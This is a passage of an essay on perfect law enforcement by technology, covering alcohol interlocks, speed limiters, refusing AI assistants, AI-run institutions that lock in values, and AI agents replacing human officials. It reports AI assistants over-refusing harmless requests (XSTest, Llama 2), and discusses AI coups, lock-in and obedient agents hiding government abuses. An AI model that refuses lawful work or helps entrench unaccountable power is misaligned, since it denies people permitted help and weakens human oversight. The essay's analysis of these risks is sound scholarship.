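Some legal scholars would object even to a device that made no mistakes and stored no data, because people can choose to do right only if they are able to do wrong.

Rich's version is the most practical. American courts recognise no right to commit a crime, but many laws forbid more than the harm they aim at. A speed limit deters only some of the people who could safely drive faster, whereas a limiter stops all of them. Rich also worries that because punishment teaches people that an act is wrong, they will learn less from it as devices prevent more violations. They may instead come to see the blocked act as simply "not done". That is welcome for drunk driving, but for less important rules it could produce citizens who comply without thinking.

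In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction*, Beyleveld and Brownsword borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In an imaginary Athens, laws guide citizens so smoothly that they hardly notice them and almost never do wrong. But these citizens cannot explain why their actions are good, so it is hard to see them as moral beings.

Beyleveld and Brownsword then ask what different people would lose. Those who obey for moral reasons lose the chance to show that they do and, more seriously, may stop thinking of obedience as a moral duty. Those who would break the rule whenever it benefited them can no longer do so, which is good, but the community no longer finds out who they are. Those who object to the rule on moral grounds lose the most, because they can't refuse to obey.

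Even so, Beyleveld and Brownsword do not reject prevention. Their examples include concrete barriers that keep vehicles off the pavements of bridges, after attackers in London drove into pedestrians in 2017. Reasoning with such an attacker at trial would come too late for the victims. They conclude that prevention is acceptable if people still understand the moral reason for it. If there is reasonable doubt that a measure protects what people need to live and act, it should probably be a last resort.

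Two common constitutional objections to prevention are that it stops lawful conduct and that it frightens people out of acting freely. Both weaken as AI becomes more accurate. The German legal scholar Timo Rademacher therefore looks for an objection that would hold even against a highly accurate machine, under the heading of a "right to violate the law". Germany's Constitutional Court offered a possible basis in a 2018 decision on number-plate readers. It held that in a free community, people should generally be able to travel without having to account for their honesty. A compulsory breath test before every trip requires them to do so, even if the result is always correct.

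Günther agrees that nobody has a right to break the law, but thinks people must remain able to break it. A machine executes its program, whereas a person must understand a rule, judge whether it applies and find the motivation to follow it. People hold one another responsible because they assume others can do all this. The same practice allows citizens to demand reasons from legislators. Günther calls perfect compliance a "false ideal" because responsibility would become unnecessary if machines ensured it.

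These arguments are more convincing when applied to a whole society than to a single device. A driver with an interlock still has to decide whether to text at the wheel, stop for a pedestrian or admit to scratching a parked car. The risk Günther describes would come from the combined effect of thousands of blocks, and someone judging each device separately might never find one that goes too far. Rich raises a similar concern, that a successful block on drunk driving could make people less careful about approving the next one.

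### Does anyone need the option to drive drunk?

The obvious reply is that the option to drive drunk is worth nothing, or at least much less than the lives lost to it. American regulators counted 12,429 deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers in 2023. Drunk drivers also take away the future choices of the people they kill.

The interlock also doesn't remove the most important moral choice, which usually comes earlier in the evening, when a sober person decides how to get home. Günther mentions Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. A drinker who voluntarily installs an interlock does the same thing, and it would be odd to say that they have given up their autonomy. A government mandate is different because the driver never agreed to it.

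A 2011 review by Randy Elder and colleagues provides some evidence on whether interlocks weaken people's self-control. It covered 15 studies of drivers with drunk-driving convictions. While the interlock was in the car, re-arrests for drunk driving were typically about two-thirds lower than among comparable drivers without one. After it was removed, the two groups had similar re-arrest rates.

This supports Rich's point that a device can restrain people without teaching them anything. But it is also some evidence against moral atrophy, which should have left the drivers worse than the comparison group. These drivers had interlocks for a fairly short time and had already shown poor judgment, so the result is weak evidence about people who have never driven a car without one.

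So the argument from moral choice is not a good reason to reject a reliable interlock. Rich's doubts about where to set the threshold are more serious. Of the nearly 10,000 people who died in 2010 in crashes involving drivers over the legal limit of 0.08 percent blood alcohol, more than 6,000 died in crashes where the driver was above 0.15. Juries often sympathise with drivers who are barely over the limit, and some studies suggest that texting at the wheel is more dangerous than driving in that condition. A detector could warn drivers above 0.08 and lock the car only above 0.15, but many drivers over the legal limit would then still be able to drive.

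### A speed limiter on the way to hospital

Suppose a passenger is bleeding heavily, the hospital is 20 miles away, and the road is empty and has a 55 mph limit. The drive takes about 22 minutes at 55 mph and 16 minutes at 75.

With a warning or a stiff pedal, the driver can ignore the noise or press harder and save the six minutes. With a logged override, the driver presses a button and may have to show the hospital record later. With a hard block, the driver can only continue at 55 or call an ambulance and hope to meet it on the way. A court could have excused the speeding afterward, but it cannot undo the delay.

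Washington's three overrides a month deal with this case quite well. The driver doesn't have to persuade anyone, and someone who speeds to work every day soon runs out of overrides. A driver could still use up all three when running late and then face a real emergency, so it would be safer to allow further overrides and have someone review them.

An interlock is harder to equip with an emergency button. Rich imagines a husband who has been drinking when his pregnant wife needs to get to hospital, and gives four reasons to hesitate before letting him override the device. Emergencies with no other way to travel are very rare. Drunk people are poor judges of what counts as an emergency. If every override brought the police, much of the saving from prevention would disappear. Without an override, the husband would also have a reason to stay sober near the due date.

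Two of these reasons do not carry over to speeding. A speeding driver is usually sober enough to judge the situation, and planning to drive slowly does not prevent a medical emergency. A logged override therefore suits a speed limiter better than an interlock. An emergency operator could unlock an interlocked car by phone after hearing what had happened, but this would fail in places without a signal, where ambulances are also likely to be slow.

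### When a hard block is justified

These cases suggest four things to check before removing a person's ability to override a device:

| | Harm to others | Clarity of the rule | Emergencies | Agreement on the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol interlock | Often fatal | A measurable number | Very rare | Broad, except near the limit |
| Speed limiter | Sometimes fatal | A number, but maps and signs can be wrong | Uncommon | Weak, since many drivers speed |
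| Copyright filter | Mostly financial | Depends on context and ownership | Almost none | Disputed |

The case for a hard block is strongest for alcohol interlocks, at least when they stop very drunk drivers. The harm from speeding also supports a hard block, but speed limiters do worse than interlocks on the other criteria, so a better default is to let drivers override the limiter and log each override. A hard block may still be reasonable for someone with a long record of dangerous speeding, because a court can consider that person's conduct first.

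The case for blocking violations in advance is weakest for copyright. A video about this week's election is worth little if a filter wrongly blocks it until next month, while money is easy to return later. YouTube can hold a video's advertising revenue during a dispute and pay it to whoever wins, which protects the rightsholder without silencing the uploader.

A rule's clarity alone cannot justify making it impossible to break. The rules segregating buses by race were clear, and it mattered that Rosa Parks could break them.

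### Assistants that refuse

A speed limiter enforces one rule, while a personal AI assistant can refuse any request it judges illegal, from a question about drugs to an instruction to send a payment. The refusal is in some ways a hard block, because it comes before any violation, the user usually has no override button, and nobody holds a hearing.

But when an assistant refuses a request, it only withholds help. The user can still rephrase the request, try another assistant or do the task by hand, so the refusal is more like a locksmith turning down a job than a car that won't start. This difference shrinks as people come to rely on assistants to file their forms, make their purchases and negotiate their contracts. Switching won't help much either if the leading assistants all follow similar policies.

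An assistant also has less to go on than an interlock, which directly measures what the law forbids. The assistant has to guess what someone intends from a few sentences. For example, under OpenAI's first *Model Spec*, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, a model should refuse to give tips to a user who wants to shoplift, but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. Much of the information is the same, and a thief can claim to own a shop. OpenAI accepted this risk because refusing would be unhelpful and patronising to real shop owners.

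Early language models often refused harmless requests. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. That model is long out of date, but users could not appeal such errors.

Beyleveld and Brownsword would let the state restrict a person only if evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that the person would otherwise commit a crime. An AI assistant can rarely be that sure about a user. Its developer is a company, not the state, so it may reasonably require less certainty before the assistant declines to help. But the standard would matter if a government ordered companies to make their assistants refuse.

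The hardest requests are those where the law is unclear. Suppose someone in Georgia asks an assistant to record a phone call with a person in California. Georgia requires only one party's consent, while California requires everyone's if the call is confidential. It was long uncertain which law applied. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage firm's Atlanta office had recorded calls with clients in California. California's Supreme Court held that California's law applied, but declined to award damages for past recordings because the firm could reasonably have relied on Georgia's law.

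A cautious assistant would have refused to make those recordings, and the court might never have had a case to decide. The assistant's guess would have become the rule for its users, without a judge or a published reason. A permissive assistant would have exposed its users to a lawsuit without warning them.

Caution can also block a lot of lawful conduct. Suppose an assistant estimates legal risk accurately and refuses any request with at least a 10 percent chance of being illegal. Nine in ten of the requests it refuses right at that threshold would be lawful. This may be worthwhile if the illegal one could kill someone, but not if it could lead to only a small fine.

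As with cars, an assistant has options besides helping and refusing. It could tell the caller in Georgia that California requires everyone's consent, suggest asking for it, and start recording once the caller confirms. Asking takes one sentence at the start of the call, and if the other person agrees, it no longer matters which state's law applies.

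## Whether laws can still change when nobody can break them

Legislators and judges often reconsider a law because somebody has broken it. *Kearney*, for example, came to court because a firm had already recorded its clients. A system that punishes or prevents every violation could therefore preserve bad laws along with good ones.

Moxie Marlinspike, the programmer behind the messaging app Signal, wrote *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013) just after voters in Colorado and Washington had legalised cannabis, and while a growing number of states were legalising same-sex marriage. He argued that the campaigns for these reforms would probably have failed if nobody had been able to break the older laws, though many people took the reforms as proof that lawful campaigning works. In Popular Science's *Moxie Marlinspike Makes Encryption for Everyone*, he asked how anyone would have known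 that they wanted same-sex marriage if perfectly enforced sodomy laws had prevented every same-sex relationship.

### Violations as mutations

Custers develops this into a theory of how law changes. A legal system partly describes how people already behave and partly sets out how they should, and both parts go out of date as society changes. Violations help show where the law is outdated, and Custers expects perfect enforcement to weaken this signal. Fewer disputes would reach judges, who would have fewer chances to reinterpret a rule. Staff shortages now give police a reason to ignore trivial violations, and that reason would disappear. When a company builds a rule into its product, users may not know whom to challenge.

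The theory rests on an analogy with evolution. Mutation and sexual reproduction create variation within a species, and natural selection favours the members that suit their environment. Species with more genetic variation tend to survive better. In law, disobedient citizens, lenient officials and inventive judges supply the variation. Rules that no longer fit people's values lose support, fall out of use and eventually disappear. Custers accepts that most deviations, like most mutations, do no good, and that evolution does not always bring improvement. Deviations only give legislators and judges more options.

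The analogy between lawbreaking and mutation fails because a mutation changes the DNA that offspring inherit, while a driver who speeds does not change the speed limit. The rule changes only when officials tolerate the speed or a court reinterprets the law. Differences in law between places are more like genetic variation. When Colorado legalised cannabis and neighbouring Kansas did not, people could compare the results, and perfect enforcement in both states would have made the comparison clearer.

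Mutations are also random, whereas people have reasons for breaking laws. Greed is as common a reason as injustice, so widespread tax evasion is a poor argument for abolishing taxes. Disobedience can also hold back good changes. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, officials across the American South defied the decision for years.

Most legal change also doesn't seem to need lawbreakers. Custers reports that the Netherlands modifies its laws every five years on average, and that the European Union and its predecessor have adopted nearly 2,000 legislative acts a year. The argument that change requires lawbreaking is more plausible for the smaller group of laws that hurt people whom legislators can safely ignore. Custers's example is apartheid South Africa, where the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves.

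### Four ways a violation can change a law

A test case gets a court to rule on a law. Connecticut, for example, banned the use of contraceptives but hardly ever prosecuted anyone for it. In 1961, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by married couples and a doctor without ruling on the ban, largely because they were in no real danger of prosecution. Estelle Griswold then helped open a birth-control clinic, and police arrested her. She was fined $100 and appealed, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban for married couples.

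People who practice civil disobedience break a law openly and accept the punishment in order to persuade others, so they do not need to escape detection. When Martin Luther King led protests in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, he wanted the police to make arrests. The arrests filled the jails, and newspapers printed photographs of police dogs attacking protesters. A system that quietly took a fine from each marcher's bank account would not fill jails or produce such photographs.

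People can also break a law for long enough for their neighbours to see that breaking it does little harm. This usually depends on the police missing or ignoring them for years.

Finally, officials may stop enforcing a law, and legislators may later repeal it. Custers gives the example of blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and have since repealed. But a disused law can be enforced again. England had gone more than fifty years without a blasphemy conviction when the campaigner Mary Whitehouse brought a successful private prosecution against the newspaper *Gay News* in 1977. Parliament did not abolish the offence until 2008. A machine instructed to enforce every law would start enforcing all the disused ones at once.

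Certain punishment and hard blocks affect these routes differently:

| Route | If every violation brings a penalty | If nobody can commit a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | Easier to start, because prosecution is certain | Someone has to sue without breaking the law |
| Civil disobedience | Possible while protesters can afford the penalties | Possible only by breaking some other law |
| Visible harmless practice | Rare, because few people can afford to continue | Impossible |
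| Quiet disuse | Possible only if officials switch the system off | Possible only if officials switch the system off |

Kolt warns that if AI agents enforce the law perfectly, people who want to challenge a law may suffer its penalties before a court hears them. A court can refund a $50 ticket, but if the system freezes a challenger's bank account or blocks their messages, they may be unable to hire a lawyer or find other plaintiffs. This is a prediction, and how serious the problem would be depends on the penalty and on whether a judge can suspend it.

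The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a broader case for resistance in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He calls the chance to resist an "accidental virtue" of law. Governments lack the resources to force everyone to obey, so they have to publish their laws and rely on most people to follow them willingly. This lets people criticise a law or refuse to obey it. Lazar compares this with insurance. When insurers could not tell who would be unlucky, lucky customers subsidised unlucky ones. Better prediction ends that subsidy unless somebody deliberately pays to restore it.

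Lazar then imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose designers have removed every forbidden option. Residents cannot steal or assault anyone, and they can gather to protest only if the designers provide a way to do so. A skilled hacker might escape some of the controls, but that would not help residents change the rules they share. Lazar argues that people must be able to contest the rules, both because moral progress requires it and because they are one another's equals.

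This is a good reason to protect resistance in general, but a weaker reason to keep every law breakable. Someone whose car won't start after three drinks can still protest against the device that stops it. In Pre-Emptopolis, though, the same designers control both the rule and the place where people would protest against it. Lawful protest can also suffer from chilling effects. *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions*, a post by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, discusses a study of these effects on minority political views online.

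### What ended sodomy laws and cannabis bans

*Family Matters*, a history of queer households in the United States, credits the first repeals of sodomy laws less to lawyers and judges than to the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey. In 1948, Kinsey reported that 37 percent of the men he had studied had at least one sexual experience with another man after adolescence began. His sample was not representative, but his findings undermined the belief that such conduct was a rare aberration. They influenced leading legal scholars, and in 1961 Illinois became the first state to repeal its law. Many of Kinsey's interviewees were describing crimes, so he would have found much less of this conduct if the laws had been perfectly enforced.

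Elsewhere, legal change depended less on violations. *Institutional Paths to Policy Change* traces Canada's 1969 repeal largely to Britain's Wolfenden Report of 1957, which had recommended legalising private homosexual acts between consenting men. In South Africa, a coalition of advocacy groups brought the case in which the Constitutional Court struck down three sodomy provisions in 1998. The coalition did not need to wait for a prosecution because the country's new constitution already banned discrimination based on sexual orientation.

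The Supreme Court struck down the remaining American sodomy laws in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). *How State Courts Apply Lawrence v. Texas in Civil Contexts* (Fradella, 2023) sets out the case's legal background. Police had arrested two men in a Houston apartment for having sex, but the legal scholar Dale Carpenter, who interviewed many of the people involved for his book *Flagrant Conduct* (2012), doubts that they were having sex. If Carpenter is right, the case depended on the arrest even though the men had not broken the law.

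Open lawbreaking played a larger part in cannabis reform. An Alaskan lawyer named Irwin Ravin deliberately got arrested for possession, and in 1975 the state's Supreme Court ruled in his case that the right to privacy protected adults who used small amounts at home. In San Francisco in the early 1990s, Dennis Peron ran an illegal club that sold cannabis to people with AIDS and other illnesses, and the city largely tolerated it. Peron then helped write the 1996 ballot measure that made California the first state to legalise medical use.

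Colorado had allowed medical use of cannabis for more than a decade when its voters approved recreational use in 2012, so they could judge the drug partly by what lawful users did. Evidence from illegal use mattered most before medical legalization, when there were almost no lawful users to observe. Licensed trials could have supplied some of the same evidence, but the federal government kept research on cannabis scarce.

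The histories of both reforms suggest that perfect enforcement would have delayed them, because reformers would have lacked their earliest evidence. But Marlinspike's claim is too strong if it means that neither reform could have happened without lawbreaking.

### Does strict enforcement bring repeal?

An old argument reaches the opposite conclusion, that strict enforcement helps get bad laws repealed. In his 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". A Boston newspaper had printed a similar remark weeks earlier, according to *The best way to get a bad law repealed*, an article on the history of the saying. People often credit Abraham Lincoln, but there is no evidence that he said it.

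In Grant's view, weak enforcement lets voters ignore a bad law. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer has proposed a modern version, in which legislators will reconsider an irrational law if a senator's daughter is as likely to get caught as anybody else. Eugene Volokh, another legal scholar, similarly expects city officials to react if cameras catch enough drivers breaking a speed limit that is too low.

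Richard Re, also a legal scholar, tests this idea in *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (2016). In the essay, a fictional speaker in 2031 looks back on the Watcher, a machine that identifies the culprit in almost every crime and usually posts the results online within 72 hours. The government first uses it only against violent felonies and terrorism. Then a financial scandal breaks, people accused of minor crimes ask the machine to clear them, and before long it covers nearly every crime.

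On its first day, the Watcher reports far more offenders than the police could arrest, and many people protest against harsh laws. But the offenders, now publicly named, are too disgraced to lobby effectively. Wealthy ones ask prosecutors for mercy instead of asking legislators for reform. Employers and parents like finding out who uses drugs, and the daily lists of criminals alarm the public. As people begin to obey and crime falls, the state can punish a larger share of the remaining offenders, and the movement to relax the drug laws fades.

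Legislators then invent new offences, and some propose making it a crime not to brush one's teeth twice a day. The Supreme Court eventually restricts the Watcher to laws that serve a substantial interest. Juries also start to acquit people who are plainly guilty but deserve mercy.

Re calls the story speculative, and it cannot show what would really happen. But it exposes a weakness in Grant's argument, because strict enforcement stops producing angry voters once people comply. A ban on something harmless may then deprive people of a great deal without producing a single fine. People who have never been able to try it may not know what they are missing, as Marlinspike worried.

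Real crackdowns have had mixed results, partly depending on whom they hit:

| Crackdown | Who felt it | Their political power | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis arrests in the US, late 1960s | Many students from middle-class families | Their parents could vote, and 18-year-olds could from 1971 | Eleven states reduced penalties for possession between 1973 and 1978 |
| Arrests for sexual or gender nonconformity in the US, 1946–1961 | Mostly gay men | They could vote, but speaking up could cost them their jobs | One state repealed its sodomy law |
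| Pass laws in South Africa, 1916–1984 | Black South Africans | Almost none | The laws lasted until 1986 |
| Red-light cameras in Arlington, Texas | Drivers in general | Full voting rights | Voters banned the cameras and left the traffic law alone |

Cannabis fits Grant's argument best. State arrests rose roughly tenfold between 1965 and 1970, and legislators heard from parents who did not want their children to have criminal records. Arrests for nonconforming sexual or gender behaviour mostly frightened people into silence, although the Cato Institute cites estimates of 6,600 to 21,600 a year, or more than 100,000 over the sixteen years. South Africa's pass laws, which controlled where Black people could live and work, led to more than 17 million arrests or prosecutions. White voters did not have to carry passes, so strict enforcement gave them little personal reason to want repeal.

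Arlington's ban on red-light cameras was reasonable if voters disliked only the cameras and still wanted people to stop at red lights. But getting rid of enforcement does not help anyone who wants to change a bad law.

An automated system would catch a senator's daughter, but it would also catch people who cannot vote. If a president had every visa overstay prosecuted, as in Rozenshtein's example, the people facing deportation would be foreign citizens. Enforcement can also take away a person's right to vote. In 2024, about four million Americans could not vote because of a felony conviction.

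### Replacing what violations used to do

Custers would give officers and judges more room to depart from a rule, provided that officers explain why. Technology could record these departures. If officers kept making the same exception, legislators would have evidence that the rule needed changing, without anyone having to break it undetected. Custers does not want to give citizens a right to break the law, because rules would be pointless if people could choose which ones to follow.

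If laws had expiry dates, legislators would have to revisit old ones, but they would probably renew most of them in bundles without much thought. A state with 3,000 offences that each expired after ten years would have to renew an average of 300 a year to keep them all. A budget dispute could also cause the law against murder to lapse. It would be safer to put the expiry date on the permission to automate enforcement. If legislators didn't renew that permission, the law would remain in force and people would go back to enforcing it.

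A legislature could also require a review whenever enforcement rises sharply, for example when an agency takes twice as many actions as in the previous year. Robodebt would have reached that threshold within a month. Hard blocks produce no penalties to count, so the agency would have to report how many attempts its devices had blocked and interview some of the people affected, including those who cannot vote.

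Court challenges brought before anyone breaks a law could replace many test cases. American federal courts can hear a challenge before any prosecution if the challenger faces a credible threat of one. If enforcement were certain, the threat would be credible, so the Connecticut couples might have won their hearing in 1961. Some courts require less. Ireland had never prosecuted the gay rights campaigner David Norris, but the European Court of Human Rights heard his case against the country's ban on sex between men and ruled in his favour in 1988. Ireland repealed the ban five years later.

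To deal with Kolt's timing problem, judges could suspend penalties for people challenging a law until the court rules. They should be much less willing to do so when the conduct could kill someone. Courts can help only when a law violates a constitution or a treaty, so a law that is merely foolish has to go back to the legislature.

Visible, harmless lawbreaking is the hardest thing to replace, because people may need to see a practice before they can judge it. Temporary legal exceptions can help. The Netherlands is letting licensed growers supply cannabis cafés in a group of towns while researchers study the effects. But someone in power has to be curious enough to approve the experiment, and few American legislators in 1950 would have approved one on same-sex relationships.

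### Rules that could last indefinitely

These remedies all depend on legislators and judges who can still change the law. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a future in which nobody can. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build an institution that enforces a fixed set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

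Past regimes failed because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology changed people's values, or soldiers and officials rebelled. An institution run by AI would not need mortal leaders or human soldiers. If it dominated the whole world, there would be no foreign power to invade it.

It could also preserve its rules almost perfectly by storing several copies and following the majority. Suppose each copy of one bit of data has a 1 percent chance of damage, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. With five copies, it is wrong about 0.001 percent of the time. Keeping the copies in different places prevents one local disaster from destroying them all.

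Such an institution could leave minor laws, such as those against jaywalking, unenforced and still prevent people from changing anything important. According to Finnveden and his co-authors, it might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling other parts of space.

The argument depends on several large assumptions. Developers would have to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them, which the authors acknowledge is an unsolved problem. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set up the institution, or one group would have to become dominant. The authors claim only that lock-in is feasible and do not estimate how likely it is. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, notes that little empirical work exists on coups carried out with AI, one possible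 route to lock-in.

Preserving the text of a rule is also easier than preserving its meaning. An institution would have to apply its rules to inventions that its founders never imagined, and an AI system that keeps learning might gradually come to interpret them differently. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest restarting an original copy of the system for important decisions, or having many copies vote. In the extreme case, the institution could ban any philosophical or technological progress that might raise awkward questions. This might keep the rules stable, but it would greatly harm everyone living under them.

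Some permanence might be good, since people may want to protect basic rights forever or ensure that nobody ever uses certain weapons. The authors also point out that an institution could resist every source of change except a few its founders had approved, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Later generations could then still change their laws, but only if the founders had included voting.

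## Who directs the system when no human has to carry out the order

An ordinary government could do without many of its human enforcers long before anyone could build an institution that preserves its rules for a million years. If AI agents find violators, issue penalties and freeze bank accounts, whoever directs the agents needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

### Orders that need people

A president who wants to jail a thousand critics cannot do it alone. Police officers have to arrest them, prosecutors have to bring charges, and guards have to keep the cells locked. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, talk to a journalist or resign. Most never do, but a president has to allow for the possibility before giving the order.

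In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left office. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals turned the dismissal into a public scandal, and Nixon resigned less than ten months later.

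An order that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose everyone who knows about an illegal order has a 1 percent chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one discloses it is about 87 percent. If five people and a fleet of AI agents can do the same work, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

### What disappears with the people

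The legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter describe four losses in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (Lawfare, 2026), a research agenda on the American executive branch's use of AI.

The most direct check is officials' refusal to carry out orders. Federal employees have reasons to refuse an unlawful order, since American law protects them if they do and a later administration may prosecute them if they obey. They may also refuse because an order offends their morals. An AI agent has no career to protect and cannot go to prison, so the three scholars expect agencies to optimise agents for obedience unless the law requires something else. Current language models refuse some requests, but only because their developers trained them to, and a government that builds its own model can leave that training out.

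The public would also learn less about government abuses. It learned about the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the mass surveillance that Snowden revealed because insiders spoke up. Agencies would design their AI agents to keep secrets, which would give officials a reason to assign them the most controversial work.

Courts could also lose the chance to halt an unlawful policy before it is carried out. Coordinated agents could freeze ten thousand bank accounts before a lawyer had drafted a complaint. The account holders would have to sue afterwards, which is harder, especially against the federal government.

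Finally, victims may not know whom to sue. People can usually find out whether the person detaining them is a federal officer, even though some immigration agents now wear masks. But if an AI agent breaks into a rival politician's computer, it may leave no evidence connecting it to the government.

These are predictions. The Lawfare agenda acknowledges that AI has not yet transformed how the executive branch works, and its authors disagree about how much of the government should use AI.

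### A president's preferences in every office

Rozenshtein had described five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the presidency in his 2025 lecture. Four of them expand what a president can do:

- **Emergency powers.** Fast AI-driven attacks could keep the country in an almost permanent emergency, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
- **Perfect enforcement.** Officials would no longer have to choose which violations to pursue.
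- **Information dominance.** The Constitution does not limit how much the government itself may say, so a president could flood the public with messages tailored to each citizen.
- **Secrecy in national security.** Congress and the courts would have to oversee systems that even their designers cannot explain, whose operations are classified and may be over within minutes.

The remaining mechanism gives the president control over how officials use all these powers. The theory of the "unitary executive", which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. On this theory, the president must be able to direct everyone in the executive branch. In practice, no president could, because the branch has nearly 3 million employees, who may misunderstand an instruction, delay it or never hear of it, and even a diligent president can follow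 only 20 or 30 issues closely.

Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit in stages, starting with an administration monitoring its employees. In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort replies to an email offering federal workers deferred resignation. The same technique would work on every memo and chat message.

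The administration would then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would use this model, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", to check each draft decision against the president's priorities. They could also use it to generate a presidential opinion on matters the president had never considered, such as a permit for building on wetlands or guidance on organic labels. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of the model's decisions to keep it accurate.

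If the president looks at 50 decisions out of a million, the people who train the model effectively settle the other 999,950, so the president's technical staff might end up ruling. A civil servant who receives the model's answer cannot tell whether the president would agree with it.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the greater power lies in sending information up to the president rather than sending the president's preferences down. A single model in the Oval Office could draw on classified and public data from every department and advise on what to do. The two systems would reinforce each other, since a president who could see what every agency was doing would quickly notice which ones were slow to comply.

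### Consistency is a setting

Sparks and Jayaram favour machines partly because a machine decides similar cases the same way, but it does so only as long as its owner wants it to.

Suppose a town's cameras record every speeding violation by its 20,000 drivers. A mayor who has the system ticket every speeding driver will probably lose the next election. Ticketing only the 40 who signed a petition against the mayor takes one extra condition in the program, and those tickets would be accurate because the drivers were speeding. Another condition could exempt the mayor's friends. A mayor could try the same thing with patrol officers, but would have to tell them whom to stop, and one of them might object.

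Many laws besides speed limits could be used this way. If enough of them are as broad as the bike-path ordinance, a government that detects every violation can bring a genuine charge against almost anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* warns that AI policing concentrates power in fewer hands and can help the authorities enforce laws selectively and punish dissent. The essay urges courts deciding whether a police practice is reasonable to consider whether a human takes part in the encounter and whether civilians oversee the program.

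American courts have given limited protection against selective enforcement. In the early 1980s, several hundred thousand young men failed to register for a possible military draft. At first, the government prosecuted only a few, all of whom had either written to say they would not register or been reported by others. One of them, David Wayte, argued that the government was punishing him for protesting. In 1985, the Supreme Court ruled against him, finding no proof that the government had chosen him because of his protest.

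Machine records could make such cases easier to prove. The town's log would show thousands of drivers who had gone as fast as the petitioners and were not ticketed. But the same log gives the mayor a choice of targets. Deleting the records of unpunished violations would protect future critics but also destroy the evidence of past favouritism. One compromise would be to keep the records without names and have an outside auditor compare them with the tickets. Only the auditor would be able to link the records to owners.

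### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, a dispute over domestic surveillance tested whether a company that supplies an AI model can refuse what an official might once have refused. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the background in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had been using a version of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two.

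ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* (2026) reports that Defense Department spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal. In a longer version of the statement in Common Dreams, Parnell called the department's wording "a simple, commonsense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions, and wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces.

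In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that where mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) added that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

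Parnell and Amodei may have had different practices in mind. Tapping everyone's phone without a warrant is already illegal, so the department would give up nothing by accepting a ban on it. Analysing purchased data is often legal, and "all lawful uses" would allow it. Under the department's wording, its own lawyers would decide which uses were lawful, at least until somebody managed to bring a case.

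On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it. A department memo argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits on how the model could be used. Those limits were only promises in a contract. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see how the department uses it.

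Two courts then reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but said the department was free to choose another supplier. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and considered the designation reasonable, citing the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Thayer had similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

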